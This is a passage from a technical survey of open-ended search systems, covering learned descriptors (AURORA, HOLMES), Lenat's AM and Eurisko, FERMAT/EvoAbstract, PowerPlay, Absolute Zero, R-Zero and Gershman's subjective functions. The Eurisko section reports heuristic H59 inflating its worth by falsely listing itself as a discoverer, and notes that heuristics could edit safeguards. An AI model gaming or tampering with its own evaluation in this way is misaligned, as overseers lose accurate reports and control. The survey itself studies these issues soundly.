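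The loss thus favours whatever varies most in the records, measured in the records' own units. In a picture, a large moving object usually counts for more than a small one because it changes more pixels. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) reports that autoencoders first learn the features that affect the loss most, while the features useful for recognising things affect it little. In an experiment on small photographs, *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) found the largest reconstruction errors in fine detail. A long enough code can hold both kinds of feature, but descriptors are usually short.

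*Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity* (2025) replaces AURORA's reconstruction loss with one that groups products by how well they perform. It also periodically removes part of the population so that the earliest discoveries influence the encoder less. These changes alter which products the system favors, but that preference again comes from the researchers.

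However, a fixed loss need not be an objective of the whole process. In DeLeNoX, the search looks for ships far from those it already has, and such ships force the autoencoder to change how it compresses. Training then lowers the loss on them, but the search keeps supplying new ships that may raise it again. The loss determines which encoder takes over, so in the terms of the regress argument it is a governing rule, but it is much less clear that the loop as a whole minimises it.

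### HOLMES: a tree of descriptor spaces

In *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems* (2020), Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer measured how strongly the choice of descriptor space biases a search. They used Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life in which local rules make patterns grow on a grid. Some patterns stay compact, like small creatures. Others, called Turing-like, spread across the grid as stripes or spirals.

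The first searches used five fixed spaces, three designed by hand and two learned by autoencoders. Each search found great diversity in its own space and little in the others. One space was meant to describe texture in general, but the search that used it found only vertical stripes at many frequencies.

A human evaluator then repeatedly chose the more diverse of two sets of patterns, and the researchers measured how often each space ranked the same set as more diverse. Chance would produce a match 50 per cent of the time. One autoencoder space's rankings matched the evaluator's choices 75 per cent of the time on Turing-like patterns but only 10 per cent on compact ones. The rankings from a hand-designed space that describes outlines matched 98 per cent of the time on compact patterns and 47 per cent on Turing-like ones. Only one person made the choices, 50 for each combination, but the gaps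 are too large to dismiss as noise.

Etcheverry and colleagues' system, HOLMES, therefore grows several descriptor spaces. It starts with one autoencoder and trains it after every 100 new patterns. When the loss levels off and the autoencoder has at least 500 patterns, HOLMES freezes it and sorts its patterns into two clusters. Each cluster gets a new autoencoder with its own space, which can split in turn. The search picks a space at the end of a branch, chooses a target point in it, and mutates the earlier pattern that came closest to that point. After 11 splits, the tree has 23 autoencoders. The type of loss and the splitting rule stay fixed, and HOLMES always records only the final picture of each pattern.

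For comparison, the researchers trained a single autoencoder of slightly greater total size on the same schedule. In all ten repetitions, its features had effectively stopped changing by the fifteenth of 50 training rounds, although it was still free to revise its descriptor. The search that used it found many kinds of compact pattern and few Turing-like ones. When the researchers lengthened the code from 16 numbers to 368, the bias reversed in favor of Turing-like patterns. They also tried two methods that train the encoder without reconstruction. These changed the descriptor drastically from round to round, and the searches that used them found little more diversity than random exploration did.

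HOLMES beat random exploration on both kinds of pattern. The researchers added connections that let each new autoencoder draw on its parent's features. Without these connections, the loss led all 23 autoencoders to learn very similar features, even though they trained on different patterns.

### Revision by human feedback

People can also steer the revision. In a guided version of HOLMES, a user scores the available spaces after each split, and the search visits high-scoring spaces more often. Etcheverry and colleagues simulated the user with a program that counted how many patterns of the preferred kind fell into each space. Eleven rounds of feedback, with about six scores each, further increased diversity within the preferred kind. The scores changed which patterns the search produced, and therefore where the tree grew new branches, but they didn't alter the loss.

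Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, use feedback to train the descriptor directly. An evaluator sees three products and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. If the answer is the second, the loss is

max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

where z₁ to z₃ are the three codes, D is the distance between two codes, and m is a safety margin. With a margin of 1 and distances of 3 and 2, the loss is 2. Training then pulls the first two codes together and pushes the third away until the distances agree with the answer by at least the margin. As the search finds better products, the system collects judgements on those too, retrains the descriptor and restarts the search from the current products.

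Ding and colleagues tested their own method and AURORA on a robotic arm and a maze robot, comparing descriptors trained once, before the search, with descriptors retrained during it. The table gives the percentage of positions that each search ever reached.

| Descriptor | Arm, trained once | Arm, retrained | Maze, trained once | Maze, retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AURORA's autoencoder | 56.2 | 63.2 | 38.1 | 46.7 |
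| Similarity judgements | 62.7 | 77.3 | 37.9 | 51.3 |

A search that used the true positions as its descriptor reached 79.5 per cent with the arm and 52.7 per cent in the maze. Retraining helped in every case. The gap between the two methods is harder to interpret, because a program computed the "human" judgements from those same true positions. This gave Ding and colleagues' method, but not AURORA, indirect access to the measure on which it was tested.

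Coverage was much lower in the final archives. With retrained similarity judgements, they covered 59.9 per cent of the positions for the arm and 27.2 per cent for the maze, compared with 18.9 and 22.8 per cent with AURORA's retrained autoencoder. A search can visit a new place but not keep it, because the learned descriptor does not distinguish it from another.

In a third experiment, the method searched for varied images from the image generator Stable Diffusion. DreamSim, a model trained on real human answers, supplied the similarity judgements and also measured the diversity of the results, so its high score for them is weak evidence. A blind study with human participants provides better evidence. In that study, 66.7 per cent of the responses rated the new method's images as more diverse, compared with 24.8 per cent for randomly generated Stable Diffusion images that a program had selected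 for fit to the prompt. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise reports that a descriptor learned from human answers matches human requirements much better than one learned from data alone.

In Ding and colleagues' method, people always answer the same question, which is about similarity. A descriptor trained on their answers learns which differences people notice, but these may not be the differences they find interesting.

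### Recent learned and written descriptors

A learned descriptor can also be noisy, which can make a repeat of an old behaviour look new. *AutoQD* (2025), which derives descriptors automatically, tested this by recording several runs of the same robot controller and checking whether they received roughly the same descriptor. In most environments its own descriptors varied far less than AURORA's, often by orders of magnitude. Even a very stable descriptor may not be useful, since it may track something trivial.

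Other recent work uses a language model to choose the descriptor. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) prompts a model to pick four relevant moments in a simulation, such as the gripper's first contact with an object, and write the Python functions that extract information at those moments. In *EliteReplay* (2026), a language model describes database queries already known to be correct, builds a vocabulary of strategies from them and assigns each new query to a strategy. The model is instructed to describe the structure of the computation and ignore wording and formatting, so two queries that differ only in layout should count as the same.

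Such an instruction serves part of the function of the loss in AURORA, and people can read and edit it more easily. But how the model applies it still depends on training data that nobody chose for this purpose. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) raises a similar concern about supervised classifiers, which can pass the biases of their training data on to the search.

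Some designers prefer not to revise the descriptor. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) fits the learned part of its text descriptor once, on 1,000 samples per task, and then freezes it, so the same text always has the same position and different runs share one map.

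## Systems that rewrite their measure of interestingness

Systems that relearn a descriptor, such as AURORA, keep the same scoring formula. A system can also change the formula. If the formula is a short program, another program can edit it, test the result and keep whichever version does better. This requires a standard for comparing versions. Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980, relied on a running record of usefulness and on Lenat himself. EvoAbstract, a system from 2025, relies on a list of known mathematics.

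### AM and its fixed heuristics

Eurisko grew out of the failure of an earlier program, Lenat's AM (1976). AM began with concepts from finite set theory and looked for new concepts and conjectures. Lenat gave it 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb. It used some to choose what to try next and others to rate the results for usefulness and interestingness. AM could add new concepts, but it could not add or rewrite heuristics.

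AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of the concept. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how AM could generalise the concept of a set of sets. The program for that concept checked that something was a set and that each of its members was also a set. AM could replace "set" with "list" in both places, assume that the edited program defined some more general concept, and look for examples of it.

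Edits like this produced useful concepts surprisingly often, and AM got as far as arithmetic. But as its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the same edits rarely produced anything of value. According to Lenat's analysis, AM had been exploring short Lisp programs, and it did well at first because Lisp can express many common mathematical functions briefly. AM still had nearly all of mathematics left to explore, unlike a novelty search that has filled its maze, but its heuristics no longer led it to useful concepts, and it had no way to find better heuristics.

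### Eurisko: heuristics with a worth

Lenat's first remedy was to have the program apply its heuristics to each other, as it had applied them to sets. "Time after time, the results were terrible," he writes. Each heuristic consisted of a condition and an action, many of them more than a page of code, and edits to such large pieces nearly always broke them. Over six years, Lenat divided the code among many small labelled fields, called slots, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to 3. Edits then began to produce heuristics that worked.

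The program Eurisko stores a heuristic in the same format as any other concept. One slot holds the heuristic's worth, a number from 0 to 1,000. When several heuristics apply to a task, Eurisko chooses among them partly by favoring higher worth, so changing these numbers changes what the program pursues.

A concept can have two such numbers. In a war game about fleets of futuristic ships, Eurisko had an entry for a weapon called the energy gun. The gun's worth as a weapon fell from 500 to 100 because simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to it. The entry's worth as something for Eurisko to work on fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent time comparing the gun with other weapons and gained little from it. This second number is closer to an interestingness criterion, because it reflects how much computing time an entry has wasted, how many interesting analogies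 it has led to, and how often changes to it have been useful.

Eurisko could also revise the heuristics that guide revision. Lenat traces one case, which began with a heuristic called H12:

1. H12 had succeeded many times. Another heuristic recommends generalising anything with such a record, so Eurisko put that task on its agenda.
2. H12 had a quick preliminary test for whether it might be relevant. Eurisko generalised the test by changing an AND to an OR.
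3. The new version passed its own preliminary test much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than before, and the test ran no faster. Eurisko deleted it.
4. Eurisko then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One said never to replace AND with OR in a condition. Another said never to generalise a preliminary test, and a third said never to change the main connective in any slot.
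5. Most of these were probably too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each of them only part of the time and recorded how it performed. The first one, and a variant of the second, became permanent.

In the last two steps Eurisko acquired a new standard for judging changes to its heuristics. It used its records of how each rule had performed, so it did not need a still higher standard of the same kind. This takes a lot of computing. Eurisko itself detected that heuristics usually run much longer when they work on other heuristics than on ordinary concepts. Lenat's explanation is that testing a rule may mean inventing and testing a dozen concepts.

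### The heuristic that took the credit

Records show which rules are good only if the records are accurate. H59, one of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote, quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. It did so by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture of high worth. Lenat and his colleagues were excited when they examined H59, and at first could not see what it was doing so well.

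H59 corrupted the data Eurisko used to calculate worth but left the calculation itself unchanged. The conjectures may have been good, since the false entry concerned only who had found them. But Eurisko uses worth to choose what to do next, so a heuristic that contributes nothing can displace useful ones. A similar risk exists in systems without Lisp or named heuristics, such as a language model trained on its own verdicts.

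Lenat found this sort of manipulation particularly hard to prevent. Eurisko's heuristics had full access to its code, so they could also edit any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify. This code had to stop the program from tampering with its own evaluation, whereas Hofstadter's inviolate level only keeps a program running. Such protection helps against tampering, but it does not correct a calculation of worth that is a poor guide to a heuristic's value.

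A second accident did no harm, by luck. During an experiment Lenat calls "daring but ill-advised", Eurisko wrote a heuristic for eliminating all machine-written heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was itself machine-written, and Eurisko happened to delete it among the first. If it had come up for deletion last, Eurisko would already have deleted every other heuristic it had learned.

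Eurisko could also edit its own control loop, the cycle of choosing a topic, a task and a heuristic. Lenat intended the program to improve this loop, but its attempts always ended in bugs.

### How much of the steering was Lenat's

Eurisko's best-known success came in the fleet game Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player has an imaginary trillion credits to spend on ships, under rules that fill more than a hundred pages. Eurisko designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and looked for differences that might explain why one side had won. It turned these differences into candidate design rules, checked them against earlier battles, and built new fleets that each followed one candidate rule and broke the others. When fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, Eurisko kept all the candidate rules involved, lowered their worth somewhat, and tried a very different design next.

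Eurisko's fleet won the national tournament in 1981. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. After the organisers changed the rules, a new fleet won again in 1982. Many of the design ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat defends this by saying that the aim was to win the tournament, and he grants that little of it would apply to real navies.

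The simulated battles gave Eurisko an evaluation that did not come from its own heuristics, but Lenat also judged its work. During 1,300 hours of computing, he read through the results about every 12 hours, removed heuristics that he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those that he "understood and liked". He credits the win about 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to Eurisko, and says that neither could have won alone. The journalist George Johnson likewise reported that Eurisko designed the fleet by principles it had discovered itself, "with some help from its inventor". Eurisko also had human help in circuit design, where an electronics professor soon decided that the program was working at too low a level, and Lenat's team moved it to a higher one.

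So a heuristic's worth partly reflected what Lenat liked. Eurisko is therefore weak evidence that a program can revise its own criterion unaided, and it is hard to separate the effect of his interventions from that of the program's own bookkeeping. The 60 to 40 split is his impression rather than a measurement. Comparing runs with and without his daily weeding would be more informative.

Eurisko's results in mathematics, where AM had started, were modest. It began with 50 heuristics that covered most of what AM's 243 had done. After about 500 hours it had considered a thousand further concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, and people who later inspected them agreed. The 200 included 11 valuable new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspects that the field was too well explored, or that his format for storing the mathematics was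 too rigid.

In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Haase writes that AM's apparent promise was not fulfilled and that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. He credits Lenat with trying to explain AM's problems, an effort he calls unusual in a field that tends to drop a project after its first few examples. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed where it did.

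### FERMAT: a score for each concept in a theory

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) revisits Lenat's problem, using a language model in place of his hand-built editing rules. The researchers first built FERMAT, an environment in which a program develops a mathematical theory one action at a time. The theory S is a network of definitions, conjectures and theorems, with links that record which entries the program used to make each new one.

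Nine production rules create new definitions from old ones, and four create conjectures, such as the claim that one property implies another. Two further actions run an automatic theorem prover to prove or disprove a conjecture. The Exists rule, for example, can turn the relation "y equals x times z" into "there is some z such that y equals x times z", which means that x divides y. The Size rule can then count the numbers that divide y. This count is called the tau function, and it equals two exactly when y is prime.

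Even a small theory allows an enormous number of such steps, and most lead to nothing of interest. FERMAT therefore needs a function I(m, S), which gives a number for the interestingness of an entry m in the theory S. The search uses these numbers to choose what to build on. Tsoukalas and colleagues took five hand-written measures from an earlier discovery program called HR:

- Comprehensibility is 1 divided by the number of steps it took to construct m.
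- Parsimony is 1 divided by the number of inputs and outputs that m has.
- Productivity is the share of entries in the theory whose construction used m.
- Applicability is the share of stored test cases that are examples of m.
- Novelty compares the examples of m with those of other entries. (As printed, the formula gives a higher score when more entries have the same examples, which is the reverse of what the name suggests.)

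The dependence on S matters most for a measure like productivity. Suppose a theory has 10 entries, and 3 of them were built using multiplication. Multiplication has a productivity of 3/10, or 0.3. If the theory grows to 40 entries and none of the new ones uses multiplication, its productivity falls to 3/40, or 0.075, even though neither the formula nor multiplication has changed.

### EvoAbstract: evolving the score

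To change the formula itself, Tsoukalas and colleagues write I as a Python program and let an evolutionary algorithm search for better programs. They need a reward for this that does not come from I, and they define it by a fixed list 𝓔 of known mathematics. An action earns 1 if it produces an entry on the list and 0 otherwise. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are these rewards at successive steps, the best measure is the one that maximises the average, over many attempts, of

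r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. I therefore guides each step, and 𝓔 decides which I survives.

The number theory list has 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems, drawn from an introductory book of problems. They range from simple facts about reflexivity to the Goldbach conjecture. A second list has 67 entries about a finite field with 27 elements, a number system in which adding or multiplying any two elements gives one of the 27.

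The algorithm, EvoAbstract, keeps four separate populations of programs and runs for 64 iterations:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads some high-scoring programs from a population and writes new ones. Its prompt also describes a set of ready-made functions that report features of the theory and its entries.
2. Each new program guides FERMAT through 16 attempts, and the average number of list entries found is its fitness.
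3. Every eight iterations, the model also looks for useful pieces of code in the best programs and rewrites them as general functions. EvoAbstract filters these "abstractions" and adds at most two to each population's library, from which later programs can draw.

Without the third step, EvoAbstract is essentially FunSearch, an existing method for evolving programs with a language model. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran both methods four times from each of three starting points. The first had only zero, the successor function (which adds one) and equality. The second, the arithmetic start, also had other operations such as addition, multiplication and divisibility. The third was the finite field. The table gives the average number of list entries found per attempt, with standard deviations in brackets.

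| Measure of interestingness | Zero and successor | Arithmetic | Finite field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (random actions) | 4.68 (2.25) | 4.44 (2.23) | 2.33 (1.20) |
| Comprehensibility, the best hand-written measure | 8.23 (2.84) | 8.55 (3.22) | 5.38 (1.89) |
| Five hand-written measures, equally weighted | 6.57 (2.45) | 5.93 (2.82) | 3.93 (2.82) |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 programs | 5.26 (1.11) | 6.46 (1.98) | 2.36 (0.40) |
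| GPT-4o, best of 64 programs | 8.21 (4.09) | 9.45 (3.44) | 3.50 (1.87) |
| FunSearch, best program | 10.23 (1.70) | 22.41 (2.68) | 11.34 (4.09) |
| EvoAbstract, best program | 9.62 (2.97) | 23.98 (10.50) | 9.82 (4.83) |

Evolution clearly helps from the arithmetic start, where both methods find more than two and a half times as many entries as the best hand-written measure. The best of 64 programs that GPT-4o wrote in one go reached only 9.45, so picking the best of many programs does not fully explain the gain. From the poorest start, however, the evolved measures are barely ahead of the one-line comprehensibility formula.

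The abstractions have no such clear benefit. From the arithmetic start, EvoAbstract leads FunSearch by 1.57 entries, but its standard deviation over four runs is 10.50, so its average is uncertain by about 5 either way. From the other two starts, EvoAbstract improves faster early on but then levels off, and FunSearch finishes ahead. Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute this to "lock-in", in which the model keeps building on the functions in the library and finds it hard to write anything different enough to score higher. The library thus carries early successes into later criteria, even though EvoAbstract is free to replace any program. EvoAbstract's programs are, however, easier to read than FunSearch's, because they consist of named parts.

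Some of those evolved parts are variants of the old hand-written measures, such as the ratio of examples to counterexamples. Others are new, including one that rewards a concept whose construction used many different rules. The search guided by these measures found addition, multiplication, divisibility and the tau function from the most limited starting point, and powers and prime numbers from the arithmetic one. In the finite field, it found the operation of adding an element to itself three times, but it did not find that the result is always zero, which is what makes the operation worth naming.

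The best measures also rated equality far more highly than a mathematician would. A high score for equality helps at first, because a search that starts with almost nothing needs it, but later it fills the theory with redundant or empty statements. GPT-4o's one-shot programs failed in a related way by giving high scores to entries with many construction steps and many connections. An irrelevant early entry could therefore score highly and draw the search further and further from the list.

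### A judge made of known mathematics

The evolving programs in FERMAT cannot manipulate their fitness as H59 did. A program for I returns a score that affects what the search works on next, but the environment decides whether the result is on the list. FERMAT's design includes this separation, which Lenat had to add to Eurisko.

The list also determines what the process maximises, just as the exit did in the maze search that approved new criteria by how often robots reached the exit. Even if EvoAbstract replaces every line of I, it will still favour whatever leads to the mathematics in 𝓔. People chose those entries because they, or the book's authors, already found them interesting.

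Suppose one measure leads to 20 entries on the list, and another leads to 5 entries and a new theorem that number theorists would be glad to have. EvoAbstract scores the first measure 20 and the second 5, so it keeps the first. Testing the new theorem even takes time from the search for listed entries, because each test attempt lasts 60 seconds. The time limit may also favor concepts that the theorem prover can handle quickly. Lenat saw the same limitation of a fixed list in programs that learn from a simulator. He wrote that a program given a simulation of Newtonian physics might find Newton's laws or Lagrange's version of them, but not Einstein's.

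A measure that has learned from old mathematics might still be useful for finding new mathematics. People also develop their taste on what others have found, and Tsoukalas and colleagues hope that extensions of FERMAT will lead to new results. Their scores cannot show whether such a measure would help, because the table reports the same count that was used to select the programs. A more informative test would evolve a measure on half of the list and count how many entries it finds from the other half. A stricter test would use the measure in a field that the list does not cover and ask mathematicians about the results. The experiments do show that a language model can rewrite an interestingness criterion so that it scores much better against a fixed outside standard than the usual hand-written formulas do.

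### Learned rewards and learned curiosity

The use of an inner measure to guide and an outer one to select predates FERMAT. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto modeled it on evolution in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). An animal learns from pleasure and pain, but its evolutionary fitness depends on how many offspring it leaves. They distinguished the reward that guides an artificial agent's learning from the fitness by which an observer judges its whole life, and searched for the reward function whose agents had the highest fitness.

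In one experiment, fitness depended on how often an agent ate, and food was in boxes. The best reward function also rewarded agents for opening boxes, even when there was no food to find until the second half of their lives. An agent that had practised opening boxes could eat more once the food appeared. To someone watching only the first half, the agent would seem to open boxes out of curiosity. The reward for opening boxes did not depend on later meals, but the search selected it because it led to more of them.

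Ferran Alet and colleagues applied the idea to whole programs in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020). Their search combined building blocks such as neural networks, memories and nearest-neighbour lookups into programs that compute a curiosity reward. An agent learned from this reward, and the search kept the programs whose agents did best on the ordinary task over a lifetime. Some of the programs it found in a simple grid world also worked well in very different tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft and controlling simulated walking bodies. A learned measure of mathematical interest would have to transfer in the same way. The researchers again chose the outer measure, and the programs could not change it.

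Language models have since taken over much of the program-writing. Tsoukalas and colleagues list Eureka as related to their method. In Eureka, a language model repeatedly refines the reward functions for simulated tasks and arrives at better ones than human engineers wrote. For mathematics, they propose larger computing budgets and a connection to Lean, a system in which people and programs write proofs that a computer can check. They say that how a program might invent its own production rules remains an open problem. FERMAT's production rules are fixed, which limits the benefit of revising the interestingness measure I, because the search cannot pursue a concept that the rules cannot build, however high its score under I would be.

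## Systems that generate their own tasks

EvoAbstract could rewrite its measure of interestingness, but not the list of known mathematics used to decide which measure survived. A system that invents its own problems is not given such a list. Each problem it invents becomes its objective for a while, such as steering a robot to a certain place or predicting what a program will print. But the system also needs a rule for deciding which problems are worth working on, and whether it has chosen its own objective depends largely on where that rule comes from. In OMNI-EPIC, for example, a language model with fixed instructions applies the rule.

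### PowerPlay: the cheapest task that is still unsolved

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, describes a framework that searches for a new task and a change to its problem solver at the same time. A task must come with a procedure for checking whether a solver has done it. Otherwise it can be almost anything computable, such as answering one pattern with another, or moving a robot arm to a target without hitting an obstacle. At step i, the search proposes a task Tᵢ and a modified solver sᵢ. It accepts the pair only if it can show that

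1. the old solver, sᵢ₋₁, cannot do Tᵢ,
2. the new solver, sᵢ, can do Tᵢ, and
3. the new solver can still do every earlier task, T₁ to Tᵢ₋₁.

If the solver can sort three numbers but not four, sorting four numbers is an acceptable task. If the new solver happens to sort lists of any length, sorting six numbers will never be acceptable, because the solver can already do it. Copying an input can count as a task at the start, but tasks this simple soon become unacceptable for the same reason. Doing an old task with less time or memory also counts as a new task. Designers can require a minimum saving so that the system doesn't spend time on tiny improvements.

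Many pairs meet the three conditions. PowerPlay takes the first one it finds and validates, and its search favours pairs that it can describe briefly and check quickly. The search order therefore acts as a second criterion, selecting the acceptable task that takes the least computation to invent, solve and validate. This favours changes that affect few earlier skills, since the system then has less to retest.

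The system can invent trivial tasks and store each solution in an unused part of the solver. Schmidhuber expects this to stop, at the latest, when the storage is full, because the solver must then reuse code across tasks. He concedes that the search is greedy and that a supply of easy tasks can keep it from reaching hard ones, at least for a time. He also describes a softer version, which weighs the solver's size and running time against rewards for the tasks it can do. This version can give up an old skill if the overall trade-off improves by enough.

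As the solver becomes more general, it can propose the next task and the next modification itself, though the acceptance rule still checks the proposal. In the strict version, the number of recorded tasks that the solver can do rises with every accepted step, so PowerPlay has an objective in the same broad sense that novelty search does. This objective is loose, because very different sequences of tasks would satisfy it equally well. People can steer the sequence by inserting their own tasks. Schmidhuber advises against letting a general version run uncontrolled on networked computers, because its curiosity may conflict with what people want.

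### Absolute Zero: tasks that Python can check

Two language-model systems from 2025 replace PowerPlay's yes-or-no rule with a reward for tasks of suitable difficulty. They also drop its requirement that the solver keep every earlier skill.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, train a single model both to propose programming tasks and to solve them. Each task comes from a program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that produces the output, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. For the first kind of task, a round goes like this:

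1. The model reads a few earlier examples and proposes a different program with an input.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program. The system rejects the proposal if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs in two runs. Otherwise, the output becomes the correct answer.
3. The model tries several times to predict the output. The share of correct predictions is the solve rate, p.
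4. The proposer earns 1 − p, or nothing if p is 0 or 1. The solver earns 1 for each correct prediction.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely in both roles.

The researchers supplied one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on code and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems selected by people, scored 48.6. The mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though all the self-made tasks were about code. Larger models gained more, with scores rising 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion.

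The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training, since the model had already learned from human text and code. The interpreter determines which tasks are valid and which answers are correct, and the model cannot edit the interpreter. This protects the system from wrong answers but limits it to problems that a program can check.

### R-Zero: answers by majority vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, do without the interpreter. They start with two copies of a language model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. Each round has three stages:

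1. The Challenger trains while the Solver stays fixed. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger earns 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch.
2. The Challenger, now fixed, writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers match the most common one.
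3. The Solver trains to give the most common answer to these questions.

Three rounds of R-Zero raised the average mathematics score of a model with 4 billion parameters from 42.58 to 49.07. Training on questions from an untrained Challenger raised it only to 45.01. Removing the penalty for similar questions lowered the result to 45.76, so R-Zero depends about as much on variety, a second fixed criterion, as on difficulty.

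### Two formulas for a worthwhile task

The table compares the two difficulty rewards without the penalties. It covers the case where the Solver's most common answer is correct, so that p means the same thing in both systems.

| Solve rate | Reward in Absolute Zero | Reward in R-Zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

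Absolute Zero gives a task with a solve rate of 25 per cent a higher reward than one with a solve rate of 50 per cent, while R-Zero does the reverse. Absolute Zero's formula favours tasks that the solver almost never completes, and R-Zero's favours tasks that it completes half the time, so the same model would learn to propose different tasks under each. Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty receive the highest reward in Absolute Zero, but their formula gives it to tasks with the lowest solve rate above zero.

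Zhao and colleagues say the reward should capture how much the solver would learn from a task, but neither formula measures this. A long multiplication might have a solve rate of 25 per cent only because the model makes careless mistakes, and practising it might teach the model very little. OMNI's learning-progress filter comes closer to measuring learning, because it tracks changes in the success rate rather than the rate itself.

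Both rewards keep the tasks changing. If training raises the solve rate of a task from 25 to 50 and then to 75 per cent, its reward in Absolute Zero falls from 0.75 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. In R-Zero, it rises from 0.5 to 1 and then returns to 0.5. Both systems' proposers then have to look for other tasks, but the formula that rewards those tasks is still the one the researchers wrote.

### When the majority is wrong

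In R-Zero, p measures agreement among the Solver's answers, not their correctness. Suppose the right answer to a question is 12, and of the Solver's ten answers, three are 12, five are 15, and two are other numbers. The true solve rate is 30 per cent, but p is 50 per cent, so the Challenger earns the full difficulty reward. The question also passes the filter, and the Solver then trains to answer 15.

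The filter removes some bad questions. Huang and colleagues argue that very low agreement among answers often means that a question is ambiguous or badly posed, or that the majority answer is unreliable. Without the filter, the average general-reasoning score fell from 31.15 to 26.69. But the filter cannot catch a mistake that the Solver makes consistently. The Challenger also gets the highest reward for questions on which half of the answers differ from the majority.

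The gains do not last. The 4-billion-parameter model's score dropped from 49.07 to 46.52 in the fourth round. A 1.7-billion-parameter model peaked after the second round, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model after the first. Training on wrong majority answers or a loss of variety in the questions could cause such a decline, and we can't distinguish these causes from the scores alone. But the Solver can get worse at mathematics even while it and the Challenger continue to follow their rewards.

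### Gershman's subjective functions

Because these difficulty rewards depend on what the solver can do, the same formula leads different solvers to different tasks. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) builds a theory on this kind of dependence. A subjective function is a higher-order function that an agent uses to select its own goals. Its value depends on the agent's internal state, whereas an ordinary objective function scores every agent by the same external standard.

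In Gershman's main example, the agent picks a goal and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in the goal state. V is the total reward that it will get on average, with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. V̂ is the agent's own estimate of V. The prediction error at time t is

δₜ = R(sₜ) + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

where R(sₜ) is the reward in the current state. The error is positive when things go better than the agent expected. The proposed subjective function U is the expected value of δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ and so on. In this sum, the term γV̂(s₁) from the first error cancels with −γV̂(s₁) from the second, and later estimates cancel in the same way. What remains is

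U = V − V̂

with both values taken at the starting state. (The estimate V̂ has to stay fixed, or nearly so, during the calculation.)

With invented numbers, three goals might compare as follows:

| Goal | Actual value V | Estimate V̂ | U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Already mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easier than the agent expects | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

An agent that maximises V always chooses the mastered goal, while one that maximises U chooses the third goal until it has learned to expect 0.7 and U has fallen to zero, then moves on. To choose well, the second agent also has to predict which unfamiliar goals will turn out better than it expects.

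The agent selects its goals, but Gershman chose the subjective function, U. He grants that, in a narrow technical sense, any subjective function is as good as any other. He defends this one on five intuitive grounds: it should lead the agent to many goals without trapping it in a loop, move the agent on quickly to goals it can achieve, reuse calculations the agent already makes, be hard for the agent to game by deceiving itself, and not depend much on how a designer describes the states. The formula, the discount factor and the set of possible goals all stay the same while the agent learns.

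Gershman also points out that such an agent can be redescribed as an ordinary one whose environment includes its own internal state. It then has a single fixed objective, pleasant surprise, and adopts each goal as a means to it. He prefers to keep the two levels partly because planning is easier once the goal is settled, and partly because people seem to work this way. In an experiment he cites, most four- and five-year-olds who had to fetch a pencil took one within easy reach. Children given the same request as an invitation to play tended to jump for a higher one, which was a sensible way to pursue an odd goal.

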